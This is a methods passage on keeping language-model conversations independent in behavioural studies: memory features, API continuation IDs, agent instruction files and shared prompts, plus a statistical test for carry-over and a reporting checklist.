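If the researcher uses a consumer app, product memory is the most obvious way for earlier conversations to affect later ones. OpenAI says that deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. Temporary chats have been able to use saved memories since late August 2026, according to Zahn (2026) in *ChatGPT*, so older advice to use a temporary chat is no longer enough. Even in an unpersonalised temporary chat, ChatGPT may use limited information from earlier chats for safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations, according to OpenAI's *Temporary Chat FAQ*. That could matter in a study that puts a model through distressing conversations.

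Claude's searches of past chats are easier to detect because they appear in the conversation as tool calls, according to Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work*. Users can turn them off under Settings > Memory. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says that Claude doesn't save incognito chats to its memory or to the chat history.

In any app, the researcher can mention an invented phrase in one chat and ask for it in a new one. If the model produces the phrase, the chats aren't separate. If it doesn't, they may still share something, because a memory system doesn't keep everything.

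A developer interface avoids product memory but can store conversations in other ways. A request continues an earlier exchange if it includes OpenAI's `previous_response_id` or Google's `previous_interaction_id`, or if it is sent to an existing message thread at Anthropic. Saving every request lets the researcher check that none continues an earlier exchange by accident. The researcher can also check token counts. Claude's total input is the sum of the tokens read from the cache, the tokens written to it, and the remaining input tokens, which are reported separately. In the example, this total should stay near 240 for every fresh conversation. If it rises by about 50 with each question, the model is still receiving the earlier exchanges.

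In behaviour tests with coding agents, files can also carry the effects of one test into the next. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, edits to this file don't apply in the middle of a session. If the model edits the file during one test, the change may have no effect until the next test, which the researcher believes to be independent. To prevent this, the researcher can start every test from identical copies of the working folder and any settings stored elsewhere, and check afterwards whether the files have changed.

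A shared system prompt affects every answer, even if the conversations have nothing else in common. To check for this effect, the researcher can repeat some of the questions with a differently worded system prompt, or with none, and see whether the answers change together. The researcher can't control the whole prompt, though. OpenAI puts hidden instructions before the developer's, and changing the reasoning effort can alter them. On Claude, reasoning settings also become part of the prompt. The ratings and choices should therefore use the same settings, or their contexts will differ in ways the researcher can't see.

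Researchers can also carry answers from one conversation into another themselves. Suppose the model replies "Debugging: 8" in a pilot run, and the researcher adds this reply to every prompt to show the required format. The model then produces every later rating with that 8 in its context. The researcher can catch this by searching the prompts for text from earlier replies. If the prompt needs an example, the researcher can vary the number at random and check whether the ratings change with it.

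Finally, a prompt may contain more than one question, perhaps because the software groups them to save money. Researchers can detect this by giving each question an identifier and counting the identifiers in every saved request. Mixing positive and negative questions in the same prompt is not a safe alternative to asking them separately, since even balanced histories changed the verdicts in Temkit's experiment.

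### A test for carry-over

Some studies have to keep questions together, and readers may want to know whether carry-over affected a published result. The simplest test is to ask the same target question under three conditions, with each conversation assigned to one of them at random:

- in a fresh conversation
- after a related question
- after an unrelated question

If the target question asks the model to choose between debugging and writing product descriptions, the related question could ask it to rate debugging from 0 to 10. The unrelated question should have the same form, such as rating how readable a sentence is, because answering any rating question might change the next answer. Comparing the fresh and unrelated conditions shows the effect of a previous exchange, and comparing the related and unrelated conditions shows the additional effect of the topic. To separate the effect of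 the rating question from the effect of the model's reply, the researcher would also have to write different replies into the conversation history, as Armstrong did.

Suppose the model picks debugging 50% of the time in one condition and 55% in another. A yes/no answer has a variance of at most 0.25. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of answers needed in each condition is

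n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

Detecting a shift of 10 points requires only about 390 answers per condition. With 200 per condition, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 14 points and could easily miss a smaller one. To test all three pairs of conditions with a correction for multiple comparisons, the researcher would need about 2,090 answers per condition.

The target question should be one that the model doesn't always answer the same way, because carry-over can go undetected when an answer is nearly certain. Temkit found that even at a temperature of 1, repeated answers in fresh conversations matched the majority answer for their item 95.9% of the time.

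The 1,570 answers must also be independent. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt produces nearly the same answer 1,570 times. Counting these copies as separate observations in a statistical test makes the result look far more certain than it is.

At a higher temperature, repeated answers to one wording are separate draws, and 1,570 of them are enough to measure carry-over for that wording. But they can't show whether the effect would appear with other wordings, because they all share whatever is peculiar to this one. If the answers come in groups of m and the correlation within a group is ρ, then n answers carry about as much information as

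n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, 1,570 answers from ten wordings are worth about 180, while the same number from 157 wordings are worth about 1,080.

Using every wording equally often in all three conditions makes the comparison more precise, because a wording that favours debugging then favours it in every condition. Carry-over still varies from one wording to another, and only using more wordings can reduce the effect of that variation on the result.

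If the provider reveals token probabilities, the researcher can avoid much of the sampling. Martorell and Bianchi calculated each rating as the average of the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. This gives a precise rating from a single request, so repeating the request adds no information. Their 8,000 assistant responses came from conversations on only 100 topics, so they resampled whole topics to calculate several of their confidence intervals.

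With the token counts and prices above, the three-condition test costs just under $10 for one target question. Testing all 100 questions this way would cost nearly $1,000, compared with 12 cents for asking them all in fresh conversations. The test therefore makes sense for a few important questions that have to share a conversation, but not for justifying a shared conversation that the researcher could avoid.

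### What a paper should report

Readers should be able to reconstruct everything the model could read when it gave each answer. "We asked each question separately" isn't enough, since it could describe a fresh conversation, a fork or a new turn in the same chat. It would be better to publish a record for every answer. For one of the forked ratings in the planned study, the record could look like this:

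| Detail | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Model and date | Exact name used in the request, date of the call, and any version identifier returned |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, maximum length of the reply |
| Messages | The complete list as sent, including the system prompt and tool definitions |
| Origin | Forked from session 3 after turn 12 |
| What happened to the answer | Recorded and discarded, with the original session continuing without it |
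| Assignment | Wording 7, condition, position in the random order, random seed |
| Stored information | Memory off, no stored thread, clean working folder |
| Result | The full reply and the rating extracted from it |

The exact model name matters because some names can refer to different models over time. Temkit used the name `deepseek-chat`, which pointed to DeepSeek V4 Flash when the data were collected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had no dated names that Temkit could record, so someone repeating the experiment can't be sure of getting the same model.

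The full replies matter because the software that extracts data from them can contain errors. Temkit's first program for extracting verdicts missed some "yes" answers. Correcting it changed the standardised effect from −0.14 to −0.17 on the same replies. Another bug produced 2,186 duplicate records for Qwen3 30B, and whether that model showed a significant effect depended on which copies Temkit kept.
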